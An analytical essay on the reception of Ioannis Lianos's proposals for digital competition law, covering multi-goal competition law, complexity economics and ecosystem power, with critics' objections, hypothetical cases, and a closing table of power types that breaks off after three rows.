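# Reception and criticisms of Ioannis Lianos's approach to digital competition law

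## Lianos's proposals and the consumer-welfare approach they challenge

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, limits what firms may do to escape competition. It bans cartels, allows authorities to block mergers, and in the European Union forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. By the early 2000s, authorities in Europe and the United States judged most conduct by whether it would make buyers pay more or get something worse. The rise of Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook made this approach harder to apply, because these companies offer many services for free and many other businesses cannot reach customers without them. Ioannis Lianos, a Greek scholar who has also run a competition authority, thinks the difficulty lies in the framework itself. He believes competition law should serve several goals, treat the digital economy as a complex system, and act against the power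 one firm holds over an ecosystem of other firms.

Lianos trained in law and sociology. He joined University College London (UCL) in 2005 and, according to Competition Policy International's *Ioannis Lianos*, has held its chair of global competition law and public policy since 2014. He was president of Greece's competition authority, the Hellenic Competition Commission, from August 2019 to January 2024. He also belonged to the Greek delegation that negotiated the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU regulation that imposes fixed duties in advance on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". ProMarket's *Ioannis Lianos* lists him as a member of the EU's High Level Group on the DMA in 2023 and 2024, and of the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal since January 2024. The European University Institute's *Ioannis Lianos* credits his work with influencing legislative reforms worldwide. The only reform it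 names is the Greek statute of 2022, and he chaired the commission that prepared it.

### How an ordinary case runs

Suppose a hotel-booking site makes hotels promise not to list their rooms on any other site. An authority that suspects an abuse begins by defining the relevant market, the set of products and places that buyers treat as substitutes. It asks whether hotels and travellers would move to rival sites, or to the hotels' own web pages, if the booking site raised its charges a little. If enough of them would, those alternatives belong in the market.

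Next the authority measures the site's power in that market by looking at its share of sales and how easily new rivals could enter. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abuse only by dominant firms, meaning those with enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers. If the site is not dominant, the Article 102 case ends, even if the site's terms are harsh.

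If the site is dominant, the authority needs a theory of harm, an account of how the exclusivity clause would damage competition. According to the European Commission's press release on the newest EU guidelines for such cases, *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), the conduct must depart from competition on the merits (roughly, winning customers with a better or cheaper product) and must tend to shut rivals out. The site may reply that the clause is objectively necessary, or that it brings efficiencies which outweigh the harm and ultimately benefit consumers. For example, exclusivity might let the site invest in photographs and reviews without rivals free-riding on them.

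In a merger case, the authority uses much the same tools to forecast what competition would look like after the deal, and whether cost savings or better products would make up for any loss. It need not find that either firm is already dominant. The Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026, replacing texts of 2004 and 2008. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), the new guidelines give more weight to innovation and more detail on claimed efficiencies, and they apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027.

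Much of this procedure was shaped by what European lawyers call the "more economic approach", the movement in EU competition law since the late 1990s to judge conduct by its economic effects instead of its form. Under a formal approach, an exclusivity clause in a dominant firm's contracts is suspect because of the kind of clause it is, whereas the economic approach requires the authority to ask how many hotels signed, for how long, and whether rival sites could still grow. Lianos accepts looking at effects but disputes which effects are considered, on whom, and what kind of economics is used to assess them.

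### What the consumer welfare standard counts

The standard most closely associated with the economic approach is consumer welfare. Lianos and the economist Chrysovalantou Milliou, then a board member of the Greek competition authority, gave one of the more careful descriptions of it in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Competition Policy Standards* (2024), written for an OECD meeting in June 2023. The paper defines consumer welfare as the difference between what consumers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, added up over every unit they buy.

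If three buyers value a product at €10, €8 and €6 and each pays €5, their gains are €5, €3 and €1, and consumer welfare is the total, €9. If a merger then raises the price to €7, the third buyer drops out and loses a gain of €1, the other two pay €2 more each, and consumer welfare falls to €4.

A total welfare standard adds sellers' profits to consumer welfare. If each unit cost €3 to make before the merger, profits were €6, and buyers and sellers together gained €15. If the merger cuts the unit cost to €1, profits on the two remaining sales come to €12 and the joint gain rises to €16. The merger would therefore pass a total welfare standard but fail the consumer welfare standard, because buyers end up worse off.

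Lianos and Milliou reject the view, sometimes expressed by critics, that the consumer-welfare standard is concerned only with today's prices. A higher price need not reduce consumer welfare if quality rises enough to make the product worth more to its buyers. Variety and innovation also count. The standard can also cover long-term effects. When a firm sells below cost to drive out rivals, buyers benefit that year but may be harmed for years afterwards, and an authority can weigh the later harm.

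The consumer-welfare standard covers only consumers in the relevant market under investigation, and typically only end consumers. Losses to suppliers, workers and other trading partners count only when they affect the price, quality or variety available to those consumers. If a dominant supermarket squeezes farmers without affecting shoppers, now or later, there is no harm under the standard. The standard also excludes benefits and damage outside the market, such as pollution that affects people who never buy the product.

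EU practice is looser than this definition. Commission guidelines on agreements between firms also treat businesses that buy a product as an input as "consumers", which might include a hotel that buys a booking site's services. Lianos and Milliou describe Greek practice as a mixture of the consumer welfare standard and an "expansive" version that also counts the welfare of trading partners. They add that Greek case law allows a finding of abuse without evidence of concrete effects on final consumers, and that hardly any enforcers try to calculate changes in consumer welfare. The standard Lianos challenges therefore guides how enforcers think more than it decides cases. Someone concerned only about the squeezed farmer could adopt the expansive standard, which falls well short of what he proposes.

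### Several goals

Lianos named his alternative in *Polycentric Competition Law* (2018), an article in *Current Legal Problems*. Polycentric competition law pursues several values and weighs effects on groups besides consumers. As he and Milliou later summarised the argument for it, standard analysis infers what people want from what they buy. But the same person may buy the cheapest petrol on Monday and vote for a strict climate law on Sunday, and Lianos sees no reason why the law should consider only the purchase. He also counts as evidence the preferences people express as citizens, above all in the constitutions and treaties they live under. In the EU, he points to the treaty commitment to a "highly competitive social market economy" aiming at full employment and social progress.

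From this he draws a wider list of things that an authority may weigh, including the interests of future generations, benefits to people outside the relevant market, and what he calls structural inequality, the exposure of some groups to domination through social processes they do not control. A transfer from better-off to worse-off people can also count in favour of an outcome, provided that it does not reverse their positions.

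In the ordinary case, this changes the last two steps, harm and efficiencies. The booking site's clause might be unlawful because it harmed hotels or their staff, even if travellers paid no more. The change can also help firms. An agreement among manufacturers to drop a polluting product might be lawful even though it raises prices, because cleaner air benefits everyone. The Greek authority adopted polycentric reasoning while Lianos led it. He and Milliou illustrate this with a 2021 decision that fined a waste-oil company €111,600. Yet in the same note, five years after the original article, they wrote that the approach's practical implications for enforcement were still to be determined. The oldest dispute about his work is whether decisions can be predictable when competition law pursues several goals.

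### The economy as a complex system

In 2019 Lianos turned from the law's goals to its assumptions about how the economy works, drawing on the idea of a complex system. Such a system consists of interacting, adapting agents, and its overall behaviour cannot be deduced from its parts. His slides from that year, in *Next Generation Competition*, list the features that matter to him: agents differ, each one's state affects the others through feedback loops, they keep learning, and small changes can have large effects. For example, a market may tip when a small lead in users attracts more users until one platform has nearly all of them.

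In *Digitalisation and Competition Law*, the fullest of his 2019 statements, Lianos (2019) argues that three trends make the older picture obsolete: futurity, personalisation and cybernetics. Futurity means that investors value a company for profits they expect far ahead, so a platform that earns little today can still command great resources. Personalisation is the use of personal data to fit products to each customer, which may leave only one firm able to serve that customer well. He uses cybernetics to mean that platforms increasingly predict and steer demand, as prices used to do, and so come to resemble small, privately run planned economies.

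If that is right, an authority goes wrong when it studies one market at a time and looks for a change in price or output. Lianos wants it to study the whole value chain, the sequence of activities from raw input to final sale, and to ask who captures the value that innovation creates. The theory of harm would change most. With the booking site, the authority would trace how exclusive listings attract travellers, whose data improves the site's recommendations, and how investors fund the next expansion because they expect future control. The authority would also measure power differently, since current market share is a poor indicator of a position that is still building.

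The complexity argument does not by itself favour tougher enforcement. Lianos notes that intervening in one segment of a value chain can have unintended and harmful consequences in another, and so can not intervening. An authority could take this as a reason to act early, before a market tips, or to hold back. He and Milliou later suggested using agent-based modelling, or computer simulations in which many different firms and people follow their own rules and adapt to each other. This research method does not yet establish what evidence would be enough for a court.

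### Power over an ecosystem

Lianos's proposal with the most direct bearing on legislation came in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice* (Jacobides and Lianos, 2021), written with Michael Jacobides, a professor of strategy at London Business School. The paper argues that the "field" on which firms in an ecosystem compete is the ecosystem itself, whereas competition law usually defines it as the relevant product market. An ecosystem is a group of firms with complementary products, usually organised around a platform that sets the terms for the others. Its complementors are the independent firms whose products add value to the platform's, such as app developers on a phone system or hotels on a booking site.

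In their 2021 summary for ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Jacobides and Lianos distinguish two kinds of ecosystem. In a multi-product ecosystem, one company bundles many of its own products and services, which often locks customers in. In a multi-actor ecosystem, a powerful "orchestrator" sets the conditions in which partners produce something together with it. Big technology companies run both at once, and having customers locked into the bundle gives them more power over their partners. One example is Apple, which took a 30 percent commission from app developers and barred them from using their own payment systems inside apps.

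They argue that market definition is poorly suited to this because it groups products that can replace each other, while an ecosystem consists of products that people use together. Market share then doesn't capture the power that comes from controlling how those products fit together. They imagine a world economy made up of just Apple, Google and Amazon, each selling the full range of goods, and write that traditional metrics would show no problem with it. That goes too far, since an authority would surely notice three firms sharing every market, but the example does illustrate their point that we can learn little from rivalry between ecosystems about how each one treats the firms inside it.

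In *Mind The (Institutional) Gap*, Lianos (2022) uses "vertical competition" to mean the contest among members of an ecosystem over shares of the value they jointly create. He traces a firm's ability to win it to three sources: weak rivalry at one stage of the chain, control of an asset the others need, and the capacity to design the ecosystem's architecture. He argues that when one firm takes nearly all the value, the rest lose the means and the motive to invest.

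This proposal changes the first steps of an ordinary case, market definition and dominance. An authority could find power at the ecosystem level, but Jacobides and Lianos would still require it to establish an abuse of dominance, identify the practices at fault and explain the "ecosystem failure" behind them. They offered a draft Greek provision, which both had helped prepare, as a model. The Commission's 2026 guidelines also cover ecosystems, but according to the press release, the question is still whether a firm is dominant on one or more markets.

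In 2021 the two authors acknowledged that no theory of ecosystem failure comparable to the theory of market failure yet existed. Lianos has continued to work on this problem. In *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt (2026) adapt research on industrial supply chains to show how contracts and technical design create imbalances of power, and they call for public as well as private governance of ecosystems. Lianos's 2022 essay recommends a "toolkit approach", in which each jurisdiction combines competition law with data protection, platform regulation and other instruments according to the institutions it has.

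### Three lines of objection

Some critics respond to Lianos by name. Many more criticize multi-goal competition law, complexity economics or ecosystem theories in general, and their arguments apply to him only to the extent that he holds the view they criticize. Their objections are of three kinds.

Critics worry that Lianos's proposals would create legal uncertainty, because firms could not tell in advance whether their conduct was lawful if the answer depended on how an authority ranked competing values or where it drew the edge of an ecosystem. They also question the proposals' administrability, doubting that authorities, courts and firms could apply such open rules at reasonable cost and with consistent results. Finally, they argue that a competition authority would overreach into regulation by deciding how businesses should share their gains or design their products, choices these critics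 would leave to legislatures and specialised regulators.

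## Several goals and complexity science: would the law stay predictable and workable?

Lianos's argument for several goals has four premises. First, as Lianos and Milliou put it, a legal system must decide what competition law is for before it can choose a test such as consumer welfare, since the test is only a means to that goal. Second, votes and constitutions, as well as purchases, are evidence of what people want. Third, the spheres of social life overlap, so a firm can use its position in a market to gain power in politics or the media. Fourth, the EU treaties require the Union to keep its policies consistent, taking all its objectives into account. Lianos concludes that a competition authority should give weight to those objectives too.

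A critic could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on an unstated fifth premise, that an authority can weigh very different interests in a way that firms can foresee and courts can check. Most of the criticism concerns this premise.

### The missing weights

*Should Antitrust Pursue Multiple Policy Goals?*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, argues that to trade competition off against democracy, an authority would need "welfare weights", numbers for how much each counts, which nobody knows how to specify. In court, each side could then invoke whichever value suited it, and the judge would have no way to decide between them. Consumer welfare, by contrast, combines price and quality using data that both sides can observe.

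The paper criticizes the "welfare dashboard", a list of all the social values that antitrust might influence, rather than Lianos's work. Unlike the dashboard's advocates, he ties his list to constitutions and treaties. But he also wants authorities to weigh unlike things against each other, so the objection applies to him. *Should Antitrust Go Beyond “Antitrust”?* raises two more objections that apply to him. It warns that extra factors could make an already difficult law harder to understand, even for experts, and argues that other policies are better designed to pursue those aims.

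A small difference in the weights given to consumers' and sellers' interests can reverse a decision, and few people could explain why one weight is right and the other wrong. Suppose an online marketplace changes its search rankings to favour sellers who cut their prices. Consumers gain €10 million a year and independent sellers lose €12 million. If a euro lost by a seller counts w times as much as a euro gained by a consumer, the net benefit in millions of euros is 10 − 12w, which is zero when w is about 0.83. An authority that chose a weight of 0.8 would find a net benefit of €0.4 million and clear the conduct, while one that chose 0.9 would find a net harm of €0.8 million and ban it.

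Adding more values makes this problem worse. If the new rankings also cut delivery traffic, and cleaner air is worth €4 million to people who never use the site, the result becomes 10 − 12w + 4v, where v is the weight on outsiders. Even an authority that had settled on w = 1 would have to decide whether v was above or below 0.5. Some of the values on Lianos's list, such as media pluralism, have no agreed price in euros.

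The consumer welfare standard also makes a value judgement, because it sets w at zero unless the sellers' losses eventually reach consumers. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) go further in *Antitrust’s Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot*. They argue that welfare economists abandoned the underlying theory decades ago because it is inconsistent, and that it favours wealthy people and corporations. Such a bias might arise because the standard measures a gain by what someone would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. Still, a firm that knows w is zero can plan around it, even if zero is unfair. The objection to Lianos's approach is best read as a demand that somebody set the weights beforehand, and pointing out that every standard contains values does not answer that demand.

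The difficulty arises even without appeals to democracy or the environment. *Multi-Market Balancing in a New Antitrust Paradigm* (Stutz, 2024) describes how the Biden administration gave more equal attention to harm to suppliers and consumers, which raised the question of whether US courts should weigh harm in one market against benefits in another. Lianos and Milliou report that supporters of the expansive consumer welfare standard, which also protects trading partners, would avoid this weighing by refusing to let benefits elsewhere excuse harm to suppliers or workers. If the sellers' loss came from a restraint on competition, the marketplace would lose the case however much consumers gained. This rule offers certainty, but it would prevent even a very large benefit to consumers from justifying a small harm to sellers.

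### What Lianos offers in reply

Lianos and Milliou's 2023 note for the OECD contains no general weights. It comes closest when discussing agreements that reduce pollution. The European Commission's draft guidelines at the time required full compensation for consumers in the affected market. Lianos and Milliou reply that consumers whose purchases cause more pollution could fairly receive only partial compensation, but they do not say how much.

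They say more about who should decide. In their view, the right standard depends partly on the institution applying it. An agency that also handles consumer protection and sector regulation might use a different standard from a general court. They also think an authority should follow the directions of the legislature and the constitution, and apply its standards consistently and openly. The Greek authority took a similar approach in its opinion on newspaper distribution, published in December 2019, four months into Lianos's presidency. It interpreted competition law in light of press pluralism, but left the wider balancing of interests to bodies with broader legitimacy, such as the legislature. This is a sensible answer to the charge of overreach, but it leaves other bodies to make the hardest trade-offs, for which a polycentric law would most need a method.

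Since 2022, Greek law has also allowed a firm to ask the authority's president for a letter promising to take no action against an agreement or practice that serves the public interest. The firm must show an overriding public interest, real uncertainty caused by a new or difficult legal question, and major importance to itself and the national economy. The authority's staff examine the request and make a proposal, and the letter holds as long as the facts do not change. The letter largely solves the problem of predictability for the firm that receives it. But a firm that has not yet asked still has to guess how the authority would respond, because the accepted grounds range from greenhouse gases and jobs to animal health, historic heritage and energy self-sufficiency, and Lianos and Milliou describe no ranking among them.

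The waste-oil decision, their main example of polycentric enforcement, does not show how to weigh competing goals either. The dominant company defended its exclusivity clauses on environmental grounds. The authority was willing to consider this defence, but found no evidence that the clauses were necessary to protect the environment. The defence therefore failed, and nobody had to weigh cleaner oil disposal against lost competition.

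In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems*, Lianos (2024) approaches the problem using the work of the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who studied how people justify their actions in disputes. They identified several "orders of worth", each with its own test of what is valuable. The test is price in the market order, technical efficiency in the industrial order, and equality and the collective interest in the civic order; later work added a green order. When two orders clash, the parties may reach a compromise, or one side may have the power to impose its own test. Lianos calls these "multi-performance" disputes, because the same conduct performs differently under each test.

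In the marketplace case, this would help an authority see that the consumers' lawyer and the sellers' lawyer are appealing to different orders, and that calling one order "economic" does not make the other irrelevant, but it would not settle which should win. Lianos hopes researchers can find equivalences between the orders and build indicators from them, and he faults mainstream economists for using the lack of a common measure as a reason to ignore other values. He's right that a value can matter even if it is hard to measure. But he also writes that these concepts need more work before anyone can apply them, which is close to what his critics say.

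The same paper proposes new measures of power, which treat a market as a network of firms and count the connections. One of them, betweenness, measures how often a firm lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose three sellers can reach four buyers only through a platform. The platform then stands between all twelve seller-buyer pairs. If one seller opens a shop that all four buyers visit, the platform stands between only eight. An authority could calculate this from trading records, and it captures something a sales share may miss. Yet Lianos acknowledges a warning from the sociologists who developed network analysis that such figures have no substantive meaning by themselves. Someone would still have to decide whether eight pairs out of twelve amounts to dominance. Betweenness also measures power, which an authority assesses early in a case, so it cannot supply the weights needed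 at the end.

Taken together, the replies offer parts of a procedure and no weights.

### Predictability is a problem for economists too

The comparison so far has favoured the consumer welfare standard by assuming that the figures are known, when in practice the authority would have to estimate them. If its economists put the sellers' loss somewhere between €9 million and €15 million, the weight at which the verdict changes could be anywhere from 1.11 down to 0.67, so even agreeing on a weight of one would not settle the case. An authority using consumer welfare alone would have the same trouble estimating the consumers' €10 million, which depends on what they would have paid under the old rankings.

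Stones (2021), in *Why Should Competition Lawyers Care about the Formal Rule of Law?*, turns this into a general criticism of case-by-case economic analysis. He is reviewing a book by the competition lawyer Bruce Wardhaugh, and he criticises the effects-based approach, not Lianos. Stones wants laws that people can understand and that apply generally, with courts refining them over time. His political reason is that people can plan their lives only if they know where the legal limits are, and it seems unjust to punish them for breaking a rule they could not have foreseen. His economic reason is that businesses rely on laws to know what they and others may do, so unclear laws make it harder for markets to work. If legality depends on a long study of each practice's effects, a firm finds out whether a practice is legal only after adopting it.

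Predictability is therefore a weak argument for preferring the more economic approach to Lianos's, though it may still be an argument against both. An authority following his polycentric approach would have to estimate effects as economists do now, but on more groups of people, and then weigh those effects against each other. The weighing would add to the uncertainty already present in the estimates.

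Stones prefers to build economic knowledge into presumptions and structured tests, which tell firms in advance what is probably illegal and what they must prove to avoid liability. This approach is compatible with several goals. Stones defines the rule of law by the form of laws, whatever their content, and he notes that Wardhaugh would include non-economic aims in the design of the tests. A legislature could decide, for example, that a large marketplace may not change its rankings without giving sellers three months' notice. The legislature would then have weighed sellers' interests against consumers' once, in public, and the authority would only have to check whether the marketplace gave the required notice. This seems the most promising way to defend the argument for several goals against the objection about weights, though it moves most of the weighing out of competition enforcement,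 where Lianos wanted it.

### Two sympathetic readers

Giorgio Monti, a competition scholar at Tilburg University, looks for a different kind of limit. In *The boundaries of antitrust in the European Union*, Monti (2023) says he is trying to build on Lianos's work, which gives his reservations more weight. He agrees that the EU treaties leave room for many interests and that economics alone does not fix the law's boundaries. He proposes four conditions: competition law must protect the interest in question; the conduct must meet the ordinary requirements of the statute, such as dominance; enforcement must protect that interest systematically; and no more specific law should already be doing so.

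The requirement of systematic protection matters most. Opening a postal market to competition may put more delivery vans on the road and increase emissions, so Monti doubts that competition enforcement reliably protects the environment. He applies the same test to inequality, and sees no space for it as a standard unless less concentration would reduce inequality whenever an authority reviewed a merger. This test may be too demanding, since hardly any policy achieves its aim every time. But it gives firms a reason to expect that authorities will not consider some values in a case, which Lianos's list does not.

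Monti also draws on Lianos to answer the claim that taxes can deal with inequality. He argues that transferring money does not give people power, while blocking a merger can change the relationship between consumers and firms. He disagrees with Lianos that competition law should follow changes in the social contract, the basic terms on which members of a society agree to live together. Monti writes that the social contract concerns all state policies, so it is odd to reset competition policy alone. He would also want a strong consensus first, which growing concern among scholars and politicians does not establish.

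His most useful idea for the weights objection is a ranking. Under EU law, firms can defend a restrictive agreement by pointing to its benefits, but the defence fails if the agreement eliminates competition or denies consumers a fair share of those benefits, however large they are. Monti calls this a lexical ordering, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. It requires no numerical weights. Suppose the marketplace had adopted its new rankings under an agreement with a group of large sellers. Consumers would receive their share, but Monti points out that some language versions of the treaty have "users" where the English has "consumers". If independent sellers count as users of the marketplace, their €12 million loss could defeat the defence without anyone choosing w. Courts would instead have to interpret the word "users", which is a familiar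 kind of question for them.

Stavros Makris, the other sympathetic reader, is harder to place. Monti cites Makris's 2021 article *EU Competition Law as Responsive Law* when observing that competition law both accepts and resists pressure to make exceptions for other policies. Lianos thanks Makris for comments on the 2024 paper, and he and Milliou list a standard that Makris proposed in 2023 among the new alternatives to consumer welfare. These links show that Lianos and Makris know each other's work, but not that Makris endorsed or adopted polycentric competition law.

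### Complexity science with a single goal

Lianos's other proposal, to treat the economy as a complex system, has attracted scholars who do not share his goals. Petit and Schrepel (2023) offer the most developed alternative in *Complexity-minded antitrust*. They write that complexity science "was never deployed in an antitrust context", and their reference list includes nothing by Lianos, although he had published two papers on competition law and complexity in 2019. A footnote narrows the claim: earlier articles discussed the usefulness of complexity science but did not deploy a new method. That narrower claim is defensible, because Lianos's papers propose a programme more than they test one. Still, the article is neither a response to Lianos nor evidence of his influence.

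Their method starts by looking at competition on three levels: the industry, the market and the inside of the firm. They use Netflix to show why. In the mid-2000s, Netflix competed with video-rental shops. Faster internet connections and cloud computing, both developments in the wider industry, then led it to reorganise and start streaming, and it later competed with film studios. An authority that studied only DVD rental would have missed the developments behind this change.

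Petit and Schrepel give competition law the single aim of keeping firms uncertain about their future. They argue that a firm that fears an unexpected rival will explore and innovate, whereas a secure one can lock in its users and protect what it has. They pay special attention to positive feedback loops, in which growth causes more growth. PayPal, for example, paid new users $10 to join, and its larger customer base made the service more useful to the next user. Such a loop can shake up a market or lock it in place, so their proposed legal test is whether the conduct "freezes or shakes the market".

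This can lead to less intervention as well as more. Petit and Schrepel see some monopolies as efficient where products become cheaper or more useful as they spread. They would replace the ban on abuse of dominance with a ban on slowing the process by which monopolies form. They would intervene if users became locked into a system that no longer improved in these ways as it spread, while an alternative still could. This would be hard to prove, because there is little evidence of how good an alternative might become if it has never had the chance to grow.

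Petit and Schrepel apply the test to a 2019 decision in which Germany's competition authority sanctioned Facebook for combining user data from different services. The authority argued that Facebook had exploited its dominance to extract too much data. Petit and Schrepel ask instead whether the practice froze the market. They doubt it did, given the rise of TikTok and Facebook's difficulty in attracting new users. Under Lianos's approach, it would still matter who captures the value of the data, and the arrival of a new rival for users' attention would not necessarily settle that question.

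Petit and Schrepel disagree with Lianos even more sharply about goals. They want competition law to unfreeze markets and leave side effects such as lost privacy or pollution to regulators, so that enforcers need not weigh objectives against each other. Complexity science is therefore compatible with a single goal, and someone can accept Lianos's view of the economy but reject his view of the law. Lianos also criticizes complexity theory in general for treating technology as the driving force and neglecting institutions, including the legal system. This criticism applies only partly to Petit and Schrepel, who credit a 1996 US law shielding websites from liability for users' posts with spurring the growth of online platforms.

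Both approaches make outcomes hard to predict. Petit and Schrepel admit this more openly. They describe their work as a call for "regulatory humility" and want enforcement to be provisional, so that authorities can adjust as they learn. They insist that firms should be uncertain about how to maximise profits, not about what the law is. But these two kinds of uncertainty probably can't be fully separated. A company cannot know whether a court will consider its market frozen, and Petit and Schrepel leave open how long an authority should wait before deciding that change is overdue.

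### A generative AI case

AI assistants are a good test of the two methods because the products are new and the market's boundaries keep changing. A company might sell a leading assistant, rent computing power to rival developers, and own a popular office program. It might then allow only its own assistant to work inside that program.

Petit and Schrepel's method would have the authority look beyond the current market for assistants, to chipmakers, cloud providers and firms about to enter. If rival assistants kept winning users, including those built on models that anyone can download, the exclusivity would probably not be keeping the market from changing. If their growth stalled because people's files and habits tied them to the office program, the authority could order the company to open the program to rivals for a time, and then check the results.

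The authority would use Lianos's network analysis to map who depends on whom. Rival developers need the company's computers while competing with it for users. Lianos also finds this mixture of cooperation and competition between Google News and newspapers. The map would include users too. Lianos and Milliou quote Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's description of the user of Amazon's Echo speaker as at once "a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product". People who correct an assistant's mistakes are arguably doing unpaid work for its owner, and a polycentric authority could consider the terms on which they do it.

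The methods could therefore lead to opposite results on the same facts. If new assistants appeared every few months but one company kept most of the value, Petit and Schrepel's test would favour leaving the exclusivity alone, while Lianos's approach might prohibit it. Under either method, the company's lawyers could not safely advise it on whether the exclusivity was lawful. A fixed duty to let rival assistants work inside the program would give them a clear answer, but the legislature would have to write it before knowing whether office programs will still matter when it applies.

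## Power over an ecosystem: is the concept clear enough to found liability?

Before using either method against the AI company, an authority would have to show that the company was powerful enough for the law on abuse to apply. Jacobides and Lianos would let it find that power in an ecosystem as well as in a relevant market. Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes from the standpoint of US law, names them in *Ecosystems in Competition Law* (2025) and asks whether the word "ecosystem" adds anything definite enough to justify liability.

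### How a platform gains power over its partners

Partners' products in a digital ecosystem have to work with the platform and with each other. In a joint note for the OECD's *Competition Economics of Digital Ecosystems* (2020), Lianos and Jacobides call the means of achieving this "glue". It includes algorithms, contract terms and the software interfaces through which outside apps connect. Customers benefit because the products work together, but the firm that controls the glue also controls a bottleneck that partners must pass through to reach customers.

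Lock-in makes the bottleneck more valuable. Someone who has bought apps for one kind of phone and stored years of photographs on it will hesitate to switch. The more such customers a platform has, the more its partners would lose by leaving. The platform can then take a share of every partner's sales, or use its data to judge how much each side would pay to be matched with the other. Jacobides and Lianos add in ProMarket that its knowledge of customers gives it an advantage when it enters neighbouring markets.

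An authority that studies one market at a time can miss power over an ecosystem. A firm might have moderate shares of the markets for phones, payments and online storage. The authority could study each market separately and find nothing wrong, even though the links between the products keep customers and developers from leaving.

Jacobides and Lianos point out that competition law has adjusted to such gaps before. One of their examples is the US Supreme Court's 1992 *Kodak* decision. Kodak faced competition when it sold photocopiers, but people who already owned one needed Kodak parts for repairs, and the Court accepted that Kodak might have power over them in this "aftermarket".

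They would limit liability to certain ecosystems. As Yoo summarises their conditions, the ecosystem must occupy a "central position", which depends on control of resources and essential services, the ability to set rules, and bargaining power. It must also be of "paramount importance", meaning that it substantially affects other firms' business. Evidence of this includes its share of revenue and the number of businesses that use it. The authority would also have to prove an abuse.

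### A platform with 30 percent of sales

Suppose a company makes 30 percent of the smartphones sold in a country, and app developers there earn 80 percent of their income from its users. If sales are a fair guide to use, each of its customers is worth over nine times as much to developers as a customer of another brand (80/30 against 20/70). The company then raises its commission, which cuts what developers earn from its users by a tenth. A developer earning €800,000 a year on this platform and €200,000 elsewhere loses €80,000 a year. Leaving would pay only if the developer could earn over €720,000 more on other phones, which is unlikely if customers keep the phones they have.

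An authority that looks only at phones sees a firm with 30 percent of sales and will probably not find dominance. Under the ecosystem approach, it would look at the developers' 80 percent and at the firm's ability to change the terms on its own. It would probably find a central position and paramount importance, and would then ask whether the higher commission was an abuse.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an authority could define other markets, such as the distribution of apps to this company's customers, where the company may have no rival. The European Commission did something similar when it fined Apple over its treatment of rival music-streaming services. Konstantinos Stylianou and Bruno Carballa-Smichowski report in ProMarket that the Commission referred to Apple's ecosystem 69 times but based its analysis on three markets: smart devices, app stores and music streaming.

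Standard economics can also explain the developers' weakness. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference 2026* (2026), the economist Julian Wright argued at the conference that Apple and Google exploit a "competitive bottleneck". Most people use only one mobile system, so a developer that wants to reach them must deal with that system's owner, however hard Apple and Google compete for phone buyers.

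Ecosystem theory is therefore unnecessary in the invented case, but it might be needed in a harder version. Suppose developers can also sell through rival app stores, and the company has less than a third of the market for each of app distribution, payments and log-in services. A developer could replace any one of these services. But customers abandon purchases when the services don't work together, and only this company offers all three. The company then has power that its share of any single market doesn't show. The value of Jacobides and Lianos's proposal depends largely on how often such cases occur.

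### What the concept adds to existing law

Yoo argues that the concept is useful only where it goes beyond rules courts already have. Aftermarket rules cover customers who buy one product and then need another to go with it, and bundling rules cover products sold together. If an ecosystem is just a set of complementary products, he thinks the law on vertical integration (one firm operating at several stages of supply) already covers nearly all of it. He adds that studies mostly find that such integration has neutral or beneficial effects on consumers, or at worst mixed ones.

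He also thinks the usual signs of ecosystem power are ambiguous. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can tip a market towards one firm. But they can also weaken as the network grows, and they matter less when people use several rival services at once. Without guidance on how to apply such factors, "ecosystem" could become a label for any large digital company. In his view, US officials already use the word loosely. The Justice Department's complaint against Apple mentions ecosystems several times without defining them.

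This objection is also made against ecosystem theories in general. *Do Ecosystems Exist in EU Competition Law?*, a paper from ICLE whose abstract does not mention Lianos, questions whether the term "ecosystem" reflects a distinctive legal theory or just describes the expansion of digital conglomerates. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2024) finds that authorities' ecosystem theories in merger cases mostly borrow familiar concerns, such as a merged firm tying its products together or controlling an input that rivals cannot replicate.

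When the UK authority reviewed Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, for example, it retreated from its ecosystem concern to a conventional one, that Microsoft would deny Activision's games to rival cloud gaming services, according to a ProMarket article sympathetic to ecosystem analysis. Yoo could take this as evidence that the old tools were enough. The article treats it as a warning that authorities will fall back on ill-fitting theories until they have better ones.

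Lianos accepts part of the criticism. He and his colleagues write that the concept "has been plagued with varieties of meaning" and that management scholars first used it as an inconsistent metaphor. Their paper defines an ecosystem more strictly, as a community of independent actors with complementary products who need a common structure and rules to get the most value from working together. The paper did not begin as a reply to Yoo, since a version of it existed in 2024.

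The complements must also be "non-generic", so that partners have to adapt to each other. A kettle and a wall socket are complements, but any kettle fits any standard socket, so their makers need no special arrangement. The complements must also be either unique or "supermodular". They are supermodular if more of one raises the return on more of the other. Suppose a better phone alone would add €20 to what a customer will pay, more apps alone would add €30, and both together would add €70, which is €20 more than the sum of their separate effects.

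This definition excludes many large companies, which partly answers the objection that any of them could count. It also covers a form of power that the concept of vertical integration leaves out, since the developers remain independent and the platform governs them through contracts and code. The law on vertical agreements does deal with independent firms, though usually one restriction at a time. But the definition does not specify how much control over the extra €20 is too much, which a liability rule must do.

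Lianos (2026) is more specific about control in his slides, *Ecosystem Competition*. He distinguishes seven types of power, drawing on a 2022 article he wrote with Carballa-Smichowski, and marks whether a measure or model exists for each. He prepared the slides for a debate with the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton on 6 February 2026, at the conference where Wright spoke. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists her as the other speaker, but its written highlights do not report her arguments.

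| Type of power | Where it comes from | Measure or model? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market power | The structure of a market | Yes |
| Bottleneck | Control of something others need, or conditions such as high switching costs | Yes |
| Process-based | Credible sanctions that would reduce the other side's gains | Yes |
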